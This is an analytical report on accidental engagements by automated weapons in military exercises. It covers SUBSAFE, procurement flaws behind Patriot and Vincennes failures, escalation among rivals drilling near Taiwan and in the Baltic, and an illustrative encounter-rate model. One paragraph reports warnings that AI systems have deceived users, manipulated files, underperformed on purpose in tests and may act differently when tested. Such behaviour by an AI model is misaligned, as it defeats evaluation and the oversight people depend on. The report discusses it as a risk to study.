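The submarine programme, SUBSAFE, achieves reliability by strictly controlling changes. The Navy started it in 1963 after losing USS Thresher and everyone aboard. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress how it works. Engineers identify every part that keeps water out or helps the boat return to the surface. Anyone who later works on one of those parts must sign for the work and provide written evidence that the part meets the standard. Without that evidence the submarine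 isn't certified, however good the work was. An office independent of the programme's managers runs audits. Each year, staff listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. A NASA team that studied the programme noted in its *NNBE Interim Report* (2002) that the Navy rarely waived a requirement.

At the earlier rate of about one loss every three years, the Navy would have lost about twenty more submarines outside combat in the six decades after 1963. It lost one, in 1968, and that submarine had not gone through the SUBSAFE programme, the Virginia broadcaster WHRO (2023) reported. Submarines also improved in other ways over those decades, so the drop can't all be credited to SUBSAFE, but it is too large to dismiss. Still, reviews in the mid-1980s found that past success had made people complacent and that they had begun to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements.

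Sullivan also stressed that SUBSAFE is narrow. It covers only watertightness and recovery, and the Navy leaves weapons safety to other programmes. Avoiding fire on friendly forces is a less stable requirement than keeping water out, because the friendly forces and the equipment they bring can change from year to year.

After the Vincennes disaster, the Navy adopted high-reliability practices on its Aegis cruisers, which have a highly automated air-defence system, according to Scharre's book *Army of None*, which Dietterich cites. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown research centre CSET, compares the Navy's use of Aegis with the Army's use of Patriot. It concludes that doctrine, training and certification can lead organisations to use the same technology in very different ways. It adds that efforts to stop people trusting automation too readily can succeed, though mishaps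 remain possible.

Dietterich concludes that nobody should deploy AI in a high-risk setting where the organisation around it can't be highly reliable. For a coalition exercising together for the first time with unfamiliar weapons, that would mean keeping the automatic attack functions off, which is close to what the pessimists recommend. The two sides differ more over what should happen by the fifth or tenth exercise, when the same crews and procedures have had time to settle.

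### Faults that date from the contract

A crew can still misread a badly designed console after years of training. Ding (2024) argues in *Machine Failing* that both older theories start too late, because they concentrate on what happens after a military receives its software. In Ding's alternative, software development lifecycle theory, contractors and procurement officials make many of the decisive choices years or decades earlier. One study of military aviation mishaps put 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions in the concept stage.

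In what engineers call the waterfall model, officials write down the requirements, contractors design and build to them, and users try the product near the end. Ding traces three problems to this process. Displays and controls confuse users. Developers miss hazards because they don't know how troops will operate the system. By the time users report a hazard, changing the design is too expensive.

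A failure in the 1991 Gulf War shows the second of these. A Patriot battery failed to stop an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks. Its software lost precision when it ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew about the problem and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they didn't expect soldiers to leave the computer running for so long.

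Ding tests the theory on four cases:

- **USS Vincennes, 1988.** The display did not directly show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, although an engineer with combat experience had fought for such an indicator, and the crew reported a climbing airliner as descending.
- **Patriot, 2003.** The Army and its contractor left operators' feedback until the design was nearly complete, too late to cure the system's trouble recognising friendly aircraft.
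- **USS John S. McCain, 2017.** Ten sailors died when the destroyer hit a tanker after its crew became confused by touch-screen steering, which designers had introduced without consulting the Navy's own human-factors experts.
- **The Kabul airlift, 2021.** When the evacuation overloaded a flight-planning tool, the Air Force's own software unit, which developed its tools in short cycles with users, put in several fixes within 12 hours.

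The Patriot case bears most directly on exercises. A Defense Science Board task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed a fault that drills had revealed. Ding argues that the drills came too late in the process. An exercise can expose a fault without leading to a fix if no one has the money, the contract or the authority to redesign the software.

The theory warrants caution. All four cases are American, and Ding acknowledges that several causes overlap in each. Waterfall development was the usual method, so it must have produced much military software that never contributed to an accident, and we can't tell from three failures how much it raised the risk. The one success lasted 17 days and involved scheduling in Kabul, where a mistake might have sent an aircraft to the wrong country but would not have fired a missile.

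Ding does not discuss weapons that a military buys quickly and that troops first try in an exercise. The theory's prediction for them seems to depend on whether the weapon is still in development at that point. If a company brings an unfinished drone boat to a drill, watches sailors struggle with it, and rewrites the software before anyone arms it, the exercise provides the early feedback that the Patriot's development lacked. But if a navy buys a finished boat and its sailors first use it at the exercise, they are again testing at the end of a waterfall process, though a shorter one. Ding thinks commercial firms may help because they are used to working in short cycles, but warns that adapting their ready-made products to military users' feedback may cost too much.

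A coalition exercise involves people whom even good user feedback tends to miss. The sailors who operate a targeting system can complain to its developers, but the crew of an allied helicopter that the system labels as unknown are not its users and may never learn about the label.

### Can a safety record survive an update?

These remedies also conflict. Ding admires a team that changed its software within 12 hours, while SUBSAFE works because it prevents quick changes. Fixing a targeting fault overnight during an exercise may improve the weapon, but the other ships sail the next morning alongside a weapon whose behaviour their crews have not seen. The Kabul engineers first tested their changes in a separate digital copy, and Ding accepts that continuous updating may not suit the most dangerous systems, such as nuclear command and control.

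The Pentagon manages this risk through formal review, which Hall, a retired Air Force colonel who analysed autonomy programmes for the Joint Staff, defends in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (2017). As Hall describes the process in 2017, a weapon's sponsor first had to compare its hazards with its benefits. Any munition that the American services might use in joint operations then needed a joint safety review, and the initial safety work was supposed to be complete before full engineering development began. Officials set measurable safety thresholds, and missing one could send the whole programme back for reconsideration. Reviewers kept tracking hazards for as long as the weapon was in service.

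Starting the review so early answers part of Ding's complaint, although a review by officials is no substitute for letting sailors try the controls. Early review helps less with a multinational exercise, because "joint" here means several American services, and an ally's weapons arrive with whatever approvals that ally requires. Hall also concedes that operational risk grows with a system's complexity, and that operators find it increasingly hard to predict how a system will perform against an adversary who adapts.

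Older automated weapons are predictable in principle. *Hands on the Trigger* (ARI, 2026) points out that Aegis and Patriot run on explicit rules, so engineers can trace why a given input led to a given output. They can't do this with machine-learning systems, which are also brittle in unfamiliar places. A good safety record with rule-based software is therefore weak evidence about machine-learning systems.

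A new record is hard to build from drills alone. Suppose a targeting program meets 300 friendly contacts and never marks one for attack. If its true error rate were 1%, and each contact were independent of the others, it would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors (0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times). So 300 successes suggest that the rate is probably below 1%, but give little evidence of whether it is one in a thousand or one in a million. The Enterprise's record, by comparison, covered a million engine settings. And if an update changes how the program classifies contacts, the earlier 300 results become much less informative.

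The Commission notes that Pentagon policy requires new testing when a change alters how a weapon operates. Hall wants more modelling and simulation, which can supply far more contacts than any exercise. Testers can rerun simulations after each update, but only for situations that somebody thought to include. CNA suggests introducing autonomy first where telling targets apart is easiest, such as under water or against incoming missiles, and moving to harder settings as experience accumulates. A crowded exercise area would come late in that sequence, and CNA notes that even air defence carries a risk of hitting friendly forces.

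Ding replies that novelty gets too much attention. AI will reach the armed forces as software bought by the same institutions, so the old mistakes are likely to recur whatever else is new. That seems right and is a reason to fix procurement, but it doesn't follow that fixing procurement will be enough. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that high-level policy cannot deal with unreliability in unfamiliar environments, and that rules have to be based on how the models behave.

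Lewis's confidence also rested on the assumption that military AI was a set of narrow tools, with anything more general at least decades away. That was reasonable in 2018 but is harder to defend now. CNAS (2026) warns militaries about AI systems that have deceived users, manipulated files and underperformed on purpose in tests, and calls for new ways to evaluate and monitor them. These problems matter less for a gun's tracking software than for general-purpose models that help staff plan or rank targets. Passing a test is weaker evidence for those models than it used to be, because they may behave differently when tested.

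The Commission trusts American procedures but warns that the United States cannot assume other countries will test their autonomous weapons adequately. It also warns that untested interactions between different countries' systems could cause unintended escalation. Allies can compare test results before a drill if they are willing, but rivals training in the same waters have no arrangement for doing so.

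## The case that the main danger is rival forces drilling close together

Some writers think the main danger is rival forces drilling close together, because a wrong shot between them can start a fight. When allied weapons hit the wrong target, the result is tragic, but the allies can stop the drill, talk to each other and hold an inquiry together. Rivals who train in the same waters have no joint control staff or shared IFF codes, and each has spent years preparing for the other to attack.

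Most of the argument comes from two CNAS papers. *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, covers military AI in general, and *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), by Thomas Shugart, covers uncrewed ships and aircraft in the Indo-Pacific. Neither paper is about exercises, but much of the reasoning carries over because drills often bring armed rivals close together in peacetime.

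This view depends more on how much harm an accident would do than on how likely it is. Suppose a wrong engagement kills five people on average, whether it happens between rivals or within a coalition, but one between rivals also has a one in a thousand chance of leading to a war that kills 100,000. An accident between rivals would then cause 105 deaths on average, and coalition accidents would have to be about twenty times as common to do the same harm. But if the chance of war is one in a million, it adds only 0.1 deaths on average, and the two kinds of accident are almost equally harmful. Nobody knows the real chance of war, and most of the disagreement is about that chance.

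### How one shot could lead to more

Shugart distinguishes two ways a conflict can grow without anyone wanting it to. Accidental escalation begins with an unplanned event. The example is the second Gulf of Tonkin incident of 1964, when bad weather and false radar returns led Americans to report a North Vietnamese boat attack that apparently never happened, and the United States went on to fight North Vietnam directly. The incident was only partly an accident, since the American defence secretary appears to have lied about it. Inadvertent escalation begins with a planned action that has consequences the planners did not foresee. In 1914, for example, Germany marched through Belgium without expecting Britain to declare war over it.

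Accidental and inadvertent escalation could both happen in a drill. If a ship's automatic gun shoots down a rival's patrol aircraft by mistake and the rival shoots back, the escalation is accidental. If a navy jams radios as part of its exercise plan and a nearby rival mistakes the jamming for the start of an attack, the escalation is inadvertent, even though every machine may have worked correctly.

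Horowitz and Scharre gave several reasons why autonomous systems could make such moments worse. A human crew can follow an order like "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", and can use some judgement about what it means when a rival's ship comes too close. An autonomous boat follows its programming even where the rules no longer make sense, and no commander can foresee every situation it will meet. They also wrote that even the most advanced AI could not understand such broad guidance. That claim is now dated, because a large language model can explain what the order means. But a model that can explain an order may still not follow it reliably in a standoff, and the software in a gun or a small boat is probably much simpler than a language model.

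Intent is also hard to read. If an autonomous boat fires on a patrol ship, the ship's government has to decide whether the shot was a signal or an accident. Human crews create the same doubt, since a captain may act without orders. But a government that blames its boat's software is giving the same explanation it would give if it had meant to shoot. And if the boat has lost its radio link, its owner can't prove good faith by calling it back. Horowitz and Scharre compare this to the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American armies fought after their governments had signed a treaty to end the War of 1812, because the news travelled slowly.

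Shugart adds three reasons specific to the United States and China. An incident would most likely happen near China's coast, in waters or airspace that China regards as its own and the United States regards as open to everyone, so each side would initially blame the other. The two militaries were also making little use of their hotlines when Shugart wrote. Chinese officials often refused American efforts to restore contact, and seemed to treat it as a reward for good behaviour rather than a way to manage crises. Contact has since improved somewhat. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, refers to a continuing dialogue between the two countries on maritime incidents. Regular meetings are useful, but they don't guarantee that an officer will answer a hotline call in the first minutes after a collision.

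Shugart's third and most important reason is the advantage of striking first. In naval warfare with missiles, the side that first attacks effectively is likely to win. Suppose one navy has ten ships and its rival has eight. If the rival fires first and disables four, it has the larger force within minutes, eight ships to six. China's land-based missiles would also do more damage if they hit aircraft still on the ground and ships still in port. A commander who thinks an attack has begun therefore has a strong reason not to wait for confirmation.

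But the political scientist Robert Powell argues that leaders who believe restraint can still avoid a war have no reason to start one just because shooting first would help them (summarised in Lin, 2025, *Electronic Warfare and Crisis Stability in the US-China Gray-Zone Competition*). On this account, an accident matters mainly if it convinces them that war is coming anyway. A wrong shot probably wouldn't do that on a quiet patrol, but it might during a drill that already looks like the opening of a blockade.

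### Where rival drills overlap

Chinese and Taiwanese forces, which train to fight each other, were both exercising around Taiwan on the morning of December 29, 2025. At about 7:30, China's military announced an exercise around the island called Justice Mission 2025. By 10:00 Taiwan had announced its own rapid-response exercises and a state of high alert, and an hour later China announced live firing at sea to the north and southwest of the island. This sequence comes from an hour-by-hour account in *Creeping Closer*, by Reed, Connell and Walberg for the research project Taiwan Security Monitor.

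The Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Special Report* (2025) counts 201 Chinese flights over the two main days. Of these, 125 crossed the median line, which runs down the middle of the Taiwan Strait. That matches the number of Chinese flights into Taiwan's air identification zone in all of August 2026, though the two measures differ slightly. There were also 18 Chinese navy ships and at least 14 coast guard vessels. On the second day, China fired 27 rockets from the mainland into the sea, and ten landed between 12 and 24 nautical miles from Taiwan's coast, closer than in any earlier exercise.

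Five of the eight exercise zones overlapped Taiwan's territorial waters, which reach 12 nautical miles from the coast, and one zone came within 5 nautical miles of the coast. According to Reed and colleagues, no Chinese ship entered the territorial waters around the main island. Chinese coast guard patrols came closer to the small islands near the mainland, reaching within 1.3 nautical miles of Matsu. Taiwan Security Monitor recorded Taiwanese and Chinese coast guard ships sailing side by side there.

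Much less is public about the uncrewed systems. China's military said that drones took part in simulated strikes on ground targets and in the live firing at sea. It also released footage that it said a large TB-001 drone had taken close to Taipei. Taiwan replied that no drone had entered its airspace. Focus Taiwan (2025) reported Taiwan's official count for the first 24 hours as 130 "warplanes and drones", with no separate figure for drones. Nothing published suggests that any of the drones could choose and attack a target without a person. More drones are likely to come. China has built a ship, the Type 076 Sichuan, that can launch heavy combat drones by catapult, and Global Taiwan Institute's *Shrinking the Strait* predicts that the ship will make drone flights off Taiwan's east coast easier.

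*Military drills near Taiwan highlight need for caution* (Goldstein, 2025) called the December drill "more likely political theater" than the start of an attack. Goldstein works for Defense Priorities, a think tank that wants the United States to do less abroad, but the details fit this reading fairly well. The ships stopped short of the territorial line, and Taiwan's intelligence agencies had seen signs of preparation several days earlier. Powell's argument implies that a government has little reason to shoot first if it believes a drill is theater. But China also uses these drills to rehearse a blockade, so the start of a real one could look much the same.

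The overlap is less orderly in the Baltic. NATO countries hold drills there, such as Aurora 26 and BALTOPS 2026, close to Russian territory and the routes of Russian ships. *Military Exercises as Geopolitical Messaging in the NATO-Russia Dynamic* (2018) argued that rivals were enlarging their exercises and moving them into riskier places, and that this could make the region less stable without deterring anyone. Nobody seems to publish a daily count for the Baltic like Taiwan's, so it is hard to tell how often Russian forces now come near a NATO drill.

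The uncrewed systems that cause most concern there aren't part of any exercise. Drones of uncertain origin have flown over Poland, Estonia and Lithuania, and over countries much farther from Russia, such as Denmark and Belgium. The Global Taiwan Institute thinks Russia probably launches many of them from old tankers in international waters. Russian warships and aircraft escort some of these tankers and manoeuvre aggressively near anyone who might board them. When the institute wrote, the incursions had killed nobody but had closed airports for long periods.

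Crews drilling near a rival can't assume, as they usually could, that almost nothing around them is hostile. A frigate in the Baltic may spend the morning practising against an ally's drone boats and then meet a drone that nobody can account for. Its commander can't lock the guns for the whole two-week exercise, because the ship must also be ready for a real attack.

### What jamming adds

Both sides expect jamming in a war, so both practise it. A jammer transmits a strong signal on or near a receiver's frequency and drowns out the real signal. A spoofer imitates the real signal so that the receiver accepts false information, such as a wrong position.

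Jamming or spoofing can spoil identification while the weapon works normally. Without shared IFF codes, a ship has to identify a rival or neutral aircraft from its civilian transponder, its route and its answers on the radio. If the radio is jammed, the ship can't tell whether a silent pilot is harmless or is hostile and refusing to answer. If someone spoofs satellite navigation, a merchant ship may broadcast a position several miles from its real one, and the targeting software then has two tracks for one ship.

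Lin argues that this could also speed up automated responses. In Lin's scenario, China uses its coast guard to restrict shipping to Taiwan. In the weeks beforehand, short disruptions to satellite navigation affect a small share of aircraft and ships. Taiwanese officials have to work out whether the cause is a fault, a disturbance in the upper atmosphere, a routine Chinese operation or the start of something larger. While they check, automated systems keep combining the unreliable data and passing on the results at full speed, which leaves the officials less time to decide. Even cautious leaders may feel they must act early. Lin expects each round of disruption and recovery to leave them less room to decide than the one before.

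The paper doesn't test any of this. Lin was a master's student when the John Quincy Adams Society, a network that favours restraint in American foreign policy, published it, and figures such as the 2 to 10 percent of aircraft affected over Taiwanese cities are part of the scenario. The effects of jamming on receivers are well understood, but the claim that bad data leads to faster shooting lacks evidence. Commanders who know that somebody is jamming them could instead order their crews to hold fire, depending on what they think the jamming is hiding.

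There is some evidence that these conditions occur together in practice. Lin cites a count of 203 Chinese electronic-warfare aircraft and similar assets that entered Taiwan's air identification zone between June 2020 and July 2025. On the afternoon of December 29, 2025, such aircraft took part in the drills southwest of Taiwan while Taiwan's forces were on alert. Neither fact shows that they jammed Taiwanese equipment.

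### Do exercises lead to conflict?

If military exercises often pushed rivals into fighting, decades of data should show some sign of it. Kuo and Blankenship (2022), in *Deterrence and Restraint*, looked for one in multinational exercises held from 1973 to 2003. Worldwide, a new exercise of this kind began every 8.9 days on average.

Kuo and Blankenship studied pairs of countries and counted A's behaviour towards B and B's towards A as separate cases. Countries that are already close to fighting may hold more exercises, so a simple comparison would mislead. To deal with this, they used a model with two stages. The first accounts for what leads one country to start a conflict with another, and the second estimates whether exercises make conflicts escalate. They found that joint exercises in general did not make conflicts escalate, and that exercises between formal allies made escalation less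 likely.

Their explanation is that an alliance shows an opponent what the partners will fight for and lets the partners restrain one another. Without one, a country may read too much into an exercise. Georgia took part in Sea Breeze 2008 alongside several NATO members and was at war with Russia a month later. Its president had come to believe, partly for other reasons, that the West would support him. NATO's large annual REFORGER exercise, by contrast, never led to a clash with the Warsaw Pact in the 1970s and 1980s. *Will NATO Military Exercises Deter Russian Expansion?* (Blankenship, 2022), written by one of the two researchers and published a few weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, applied the finding to Europe. It concluded that exercises among NATO members should help to protect the Baltic states, but that exercises with Ukraine were unlikely to deter Russia on their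 own.

These results count against the fear that exercises generally provoke wars. They are less applicable to the Taiwan Strait, because Taiwan has no formal alliance with the United States and Justice Mission 2025 was one country's exercise, not a joint one. The data also end in 2003, before armed drones were common. Most importantly, the study measures how governments respond to exercises, which bears on inadvertent escalation, but not what happens after a weapon hits the wrong aircraft during an exercise.

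Research on Korea is more detailed and less settled. *War Games* (D'Orazio, 2012) examines American and South Korean exercises from 1998 to 2010. It uses software to identify North Korea's hostile statements and actions towards the two countries in news reports, then compares the weekly totals during exercises with those at other times. It finds no systematic increase, even around more intense drills, such as those with live fire or an aircraft carrier. If anything, journalists pay more attention to North Korea during exercises, which should have made an increase easier to find. *Joint Military Exercises and Crisis Dynamics on the Korean Peninsula* (Bernhardt and Sukin, 2021) argues instead that the exercises provoke hostile rhetoric and actions from North Korea rather than deterring it. Bernhardt and Sukin say this response shows that North Korea takes the exercises seriously as a threat.

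D'Orazio offers two reasons for the calm in the weekly figures. North Korea is hostile so much of the time that its response to an exercise hardly stands out, and it generally learns of exercises in advance, so it knows they are not attacks. Advance notice is less reassuring near Taiwan, where it can be short. In December 2025 China's military claimed to be practising strikes in the middle of the strait about an hour after it announced the exercise, although it gave a day's warning of the rocket fire. The Institute for the Study of War notes that China increasingly stresses how quickly it can begin such drills. If advance notice keeps drills in Korea from being mistaken for attacks, shorter notice elsewhere weakens that protection.

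No comparable studies exist for AI. Horowitz, who writes mainly about nuclear weapons, says there is too little evidence to judge empirically how AI will affect stability, and that it could strengthen or weaken it. Leaders might trust a new system too much, or fear of an accident might make them more careful about where they use it.

### Accidents between rivals that did not lead to war

Two recent incidents are useful to study because governments could have let them escalate. On March 9, 2022, India accidentally launched a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile, which flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. Two days later, India's defence ministry said that a technical malfunction during routine maintenance had caused the launch, and in August the Indian Air Force dismissed three officers for not following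 standard procedure. Pakistan protested and asked for a joint investigation, but it did not retaliate.

This incident was a severe test of how countries respond after an accident, although it did not involve an exercise or an autonomous weapon. It was not even an accidental engagement as defined here, because no person or machine had selected a target. A nuclear-armed country waited two days for a public explanation of why its rival's missile had landed on its territory, and it stayed calm. That might have been harder if the missile had hit an airliner or a block of flats.

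In March 2023, a Russian military aircraft harassed an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea and then collided with it. The drone crashed in international waters, and the United States did not respond with force. Shugart mentions the case to show that rules of behaviour cannot stop a state that wants to break them. The incident is poor evidence about automation, since people flew both aircraft, the Reaper by remote control.

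Older cases also support this view. *Why De-escalation Is Bad Policy* (2019), which criticises American restraint, lists North Korea's capture of the USS Pueblo in 1968, the collision of a Chinese fighter with an American surveillance aircraft in 2001, and Iran's shooting down of an American drone in 2019. Shugart accepts that few major wars have begun with an accident, and adds that many historians no longer think the First World War did.

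The record is good evidence that accidents between rivals don't usually cause wars, but it gives only a rough upper limit on the risk. Even thirty serious incidents without a war would suggest only that the chance of war is below about one in ten per incident. The record also comes mostly from encounters in which people on both sides had time to think.

### Losing a machine instead of a crew

Nobody died when the Reaper went down, which some writers see as a reason for optimism. Shugart suggests that uncrewed systems could be a stabilising "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation. A government that wants to show resolve could attack a drone instead of a ship with 300 people aboard, and the owner could accept the loss without answering for dead sailors.

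A few cases support this. After Iran shot down the American drone in 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last moment, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The strike came close enough to show that shooting down a drone can still risk escalation. In 2022 Taiwan let its forces fire on small drones over Kinmen, an island group beside the Chinese coast, even when it couldn't prove that the Chinese military had sent them. Taiwan's forces shot one down, and according to the Global Taiwan Institute the incursions effectively stopped.

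The reply is that leaders may accept more danger when they believe fewer lives are at stake, as Horowitz and Scharre warn. They note that drones had already been involved in several escalatory incidents, in places such as the South China Sea and the Strait of Hormuz. If losing a drone is a tenth as likely to start a fight as losing a crewed aircraft, but rivals lose drones twenty times as often, drone losses carry twice the total risk. Shugart also points out that a rival may provoke an uncrewed system on purpose, to see how its software or its distant operators react. A drill would be a good place to try this, since many of the systems are in use and their owners are practicing tactics with them.

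The half-rung argument also covers only cases in which another party destroys an uncrewed system. In an accidental engagement by an autonomous weapon, the uncrewed system may be the one that shoots, and its target may be a crewed patrol aircraft or coast guard cutter. Shugart thinks that encounters between crewed and uncrewed craft are at least as likely as those between two uncrewed craft, and may carry higher stakes. The drone boat's owner would have lost nothing, but the other government would have to decide how to respond to the deaths of its crew members.

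## How crowding changes the odds of a wrong engagement

A rival's or an ally's boat can fire on the wrong target only after it encounters something it can mistake for an enemy. The example below shows how quickly such encounters multiply as an exercise area fills up. Its numbers are invented to illustrate how the quantities depend on one another, and they do not estimate the risk of any real drill.

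### Counting encounters

Suppose boats wander at random over a stretch of sea. An encounter happens when two of them come within a distance r of each other, close enough that one boat's software has to decide what the other is. Treat one boat of the pair as standing still. The other moves past at their relative speed v for a time T, and sweeps out a strip vT long and 2r wide. If the still boat is equally likely to be anywhere in an area A, the chance that it lies in the strip is 2rvT/A. N boats make N(N−1)/2 pairs, so:

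expected encounters = [N(N−1)/2] × 2rvT/A

Suppose a drill has 40 boats in 10,000 square kilometres for 10 hours, moving at 40 km/h relative to each other, and an encounter occurs when two boats come within 1 km. Relative to any other boat, each boat sweeps a strip 400 km long and 2 km wide, which is 8% of the area. Forty boats make 780 pairs, so the drill produces about 62 encounters. Doubling the number of boats to 80 makes 3,160 pairs and about 253 encounters, roughly four times as many.

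Better sensors also raise the number of encounters. If the software tries to classify everything within 5 km instead of 1 km, the original 40 boats have about 312 encounters, even though they are no closer together.

To isolate the effect of bringing forces together, count only encounters between parties. Two parties of 20 boats have 32 of them. Add a third party of 20 and the number triples to 96, because the newcomers meet both of the others and those two still meet each other. (This leaves out accidents within a single force, which also happen.)

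The number of parties matters even if the number of boats stays the same, as this table shows for 60 boats in the same area.

| How the 60 boats are divided | All encounters | Encounters between parties |
|---|---|---|
| One party of 60 | 142 | 0 |
| Two parties of 30 | 142 | 72 |
| Three parties of 20 | 142 | 96 |
| Six parties of 10 | 142 | 120 |

### From an encounter to a wrong shot

An encounter causes harm only if the software wrongly labels the other boat as hostile and every safeguard against that error, such as the operator's veto or the lock on the gun, also fails. Suppose the software makes a false hostile call in 1 of 1,000 encounters between parties, and the safeguards all fail in 1 of 100 such calls. A hundred drills with three parties of 20 boats produce 9,600 encounters, which lead on average to about 10 false calls and 0.096 wrong engagements. The chance of at least one wrong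 engagement is 1 − e^(−0.096), or about 9%, compared with about 3% for two parties.

The 9% figure depends on guesses. If the barriers fail in 1 of 10 false calls, the chance rises to 62%, and if they fail in 1 of 1,000, it falls to 1%. The comparison between drills is more reliable, because three parties should expect three times as many wrong engagements as two whatever the error rates are, as long as they are the same in both drills.

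The odds also depend on what the error rate measures. The example assumes that only one boat in each pair could fire on the other. If both carry armed software with the same error rates, either could make a mistake in each encounter, and the 9% rises to about 17%. The number of classifications per encounter matters too. At these speeds an average pass lasts a little over two minutes, so a program that updates once a second classifies the same boat about 140 times. A program that errs in 1 of 1,000 single looks could therefore have a much higher error rate per encounter. How much higher depends on how often successive looks repeat the same mistake, and on whether the designers require several hostile results in a row before the program reports a boat as hostile.

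### When almost nothing is hostile

Crowding adds friendly contacts without adding enemies, which makes each hostile call less likely to be right. Suppose a ship tracks 10,000 contacts during an operation, and only one is hostile. A classifier that never misses a hostile and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everything else will flag the one enemy and about ten friends or neutrals, so a hostile call is right about 1 time in 11. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. A crew told that the classifier is "99.9% accurate" may well assume that a hostile call is almost certainly right.

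A classifier ten times better would wrongly flag about one track, and its hostile calls would be right half the time. But most drills have no true hostile, so every hostile call is wrong however good the classifier is, and better software only makes such calls rarer.

Role-playing increases the share of hostile calls that are false. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 tracks are friendly units imitating attackers, and the software flags 90 of them because they behave like attackers. This brings the total to about 100 false calls. If one real intruder is also present, a hostile call is right about 1 time in 101. Those 90 labels are correct within the scenario, and the crew is supposed to act on them, but they become dangerous if they reach a weapon that can fire, and only then.

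The best real figures on exposure come from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, in a review of the Patriot missile system's performance by the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in 30 days. About 60 Patriot fire units were deployed, roughly a third of them from four partner nations. The units engaged nine enemy missiles, so friendly flights outnumbered enemy targets by about 4,000 to 1. The Board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft by Patriot units "in the millions", and reasoned that with so many, even very unlikely failures could lead to fratricide.

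The Board did not count actual observations, but there would have been about 2.5 million if every fire unit had seen every flight once. Patriot units fired on friendly aircraft in two incidents, after the system had misclassified an aircraft as a missile. That is less than one wrong engagement per million possible observations, a rate that would look excellent in a test report. But for the same month, the U.S. Army Research Laboratory puts Patriot's fratricide rate at 18% of its engagements, which matches two wrong engagements out of eleven.

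Many flights probably never came within a given unit's radar range, in which case the true rate per observation was higher than one in a million. An exercise exposes friendly aircraft to far fewer live weapons for far less time than the war did. But friends usually outnumber enemies by an even larger ratio in an exercise, so the few engagements that occur are more likely to be mistakes.

### Where real traffic departs from the formula

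Air traffic researchers have long used the same reasoning, which they call the gas model because it treats aircraft like molecules that collide at random. In *Aircraft collision models*, Endoh (1982) generalised it to allow for how aircraft headings and altitudes are distributed. The boat formula is the two-dimensional version. Aircraft must also be at about the same height to meet, so encounters are rarer for the same number of craft per square kilometre.

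Sunil, Þórđarson and colleagues (2018) ran the most useful test of the gas model for this report in *Analyzing the Effect of Traffic Scenario Properties on Conflict Count Models*. They simulated hundreds of thousands of airliner flights and counted conflicts, meaning pairs of aircraft on course to come within 5 nautical miles and 1,000 feet of each other in the next five minutes. When the traffic was spread evenly and flew in all directions, the model's prediction was 97.6% accurate.

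In their version, "relative speed" is also explained as an average over all directions of travel. Two craft that each travel at speed V close at 2V when they meet head-on and at zero when they travel side by side, and the average is 4V/π, or about 1.27V. The 40 km/h in the boat example corresponds to boats that each travel at about 31 km/h. If each boat travelled at 40 km/h, the number of encounters would rise from 62 to 79.

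Sunil and colleagues then violated the model's assumptions one at a time. When traffic bunched in the middle of the area, the simulation produced 1.7 times as many conflicts as the simple model predicted, and 2.1 times as many when the bunch was tighter. Crowding into a few altitudes raised the count by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6. When most aircraft headed in roughly the same direction, the count fell to about 0.8 times the prediction. Varying the speeds around the same average made almost no difference. In every case the number of conflicts still grew with the number of pairs, as the simple model predicted, so only its multiplier was wrong.

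No one seems to have run such a test for a military drill, where the multiplier could be larger because ships gather around a target hulk or a landing beach. Units playing the enemy also seek out the defenders, so 20 planned attack runs produce 20 encounters however large the area is. But encounters that crews don't expect are probably more dangerous, and the model of random movement describes those best.

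Avoiding one encounter can also cause another. Jardin (2004) showed that for aircraft on free routes, resolving one conflict may set off a chain reaction that creates more conflicts overall. Similarly, an uncrewed boat that swerves to avoid an ally may steer into the path of a third party's boat.

If each of three parties has its own third of the sea, by contrast, encounters between parties fall to almost nothing, except along the boundaries. The total number of encounters hardly changes, because each party's 20 boats now share a third of the space. Encounters within parties rise from about 46 to 137, compared with 142 encounters of all kinds before. Separate lanes therefore mostly replace encounters between parties with encounters between boats that share codes and a chain of command, which should be easier to handle correctly.

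The 9% figure also assumes that encounters are independent, so an error in one doesn't make an error in another more likely. That assumption fails when many errors have a common cause. Suppose one party brings 20 boats of a type that another party's software always misidentifies as hostile. Those two parties meet about 32 times in a drill, which would produce about 32 false identifications, compared with about one in every 30 drills at the earlier rate. If the barriers still fail 1 time in 100, the chance of a wrong engagement in that drill is about 27%, compared with about 0.1% in an ordinary three-party drill. Common-cause failures would therefore make a few drills far more dangerous than the average suggests, while most would be safer.

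The barriers may also fail for the same reason the software made the false call. If the software flags a boat partly because it sent no IFF reply, then checking for an IFF reply adds no protection, and the 1 in 100 could be closer to 1 in 1. The odds could also fall, because a crew that has seen a dozen false calls about the same boats by noon may stop believing them, or may report the fault and have the drill halted.

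### How the Pentagon rates a hazard

Engineers who certify weapons face the same shortage of reliable numbers. American programmes rate hazards using the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), or MIL-STD-882E. Assessors first assign each hazard to one of four severity categories. The worst, "catastrophic", includes anything that could kill a person or cause at least $10 million in losses. They then choose one of six probability levels, from "frequent" to "eliminated", and use a matrix to combine the two ratings into a risk level.

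The standard rates a hazard that could kill someone as high risk if it is likely to occur at some time in the life of an item, serious if it is unlikely but possible, and medium if it is "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million. Such a hazard can't be rated "low". It stays at medium or above unless it is removed, and the standard doesn't count any amount of training, doctrine or warning as removal. An accidental engagement that could kill someone therefore rates at least medium for as long as the weapon can fire.

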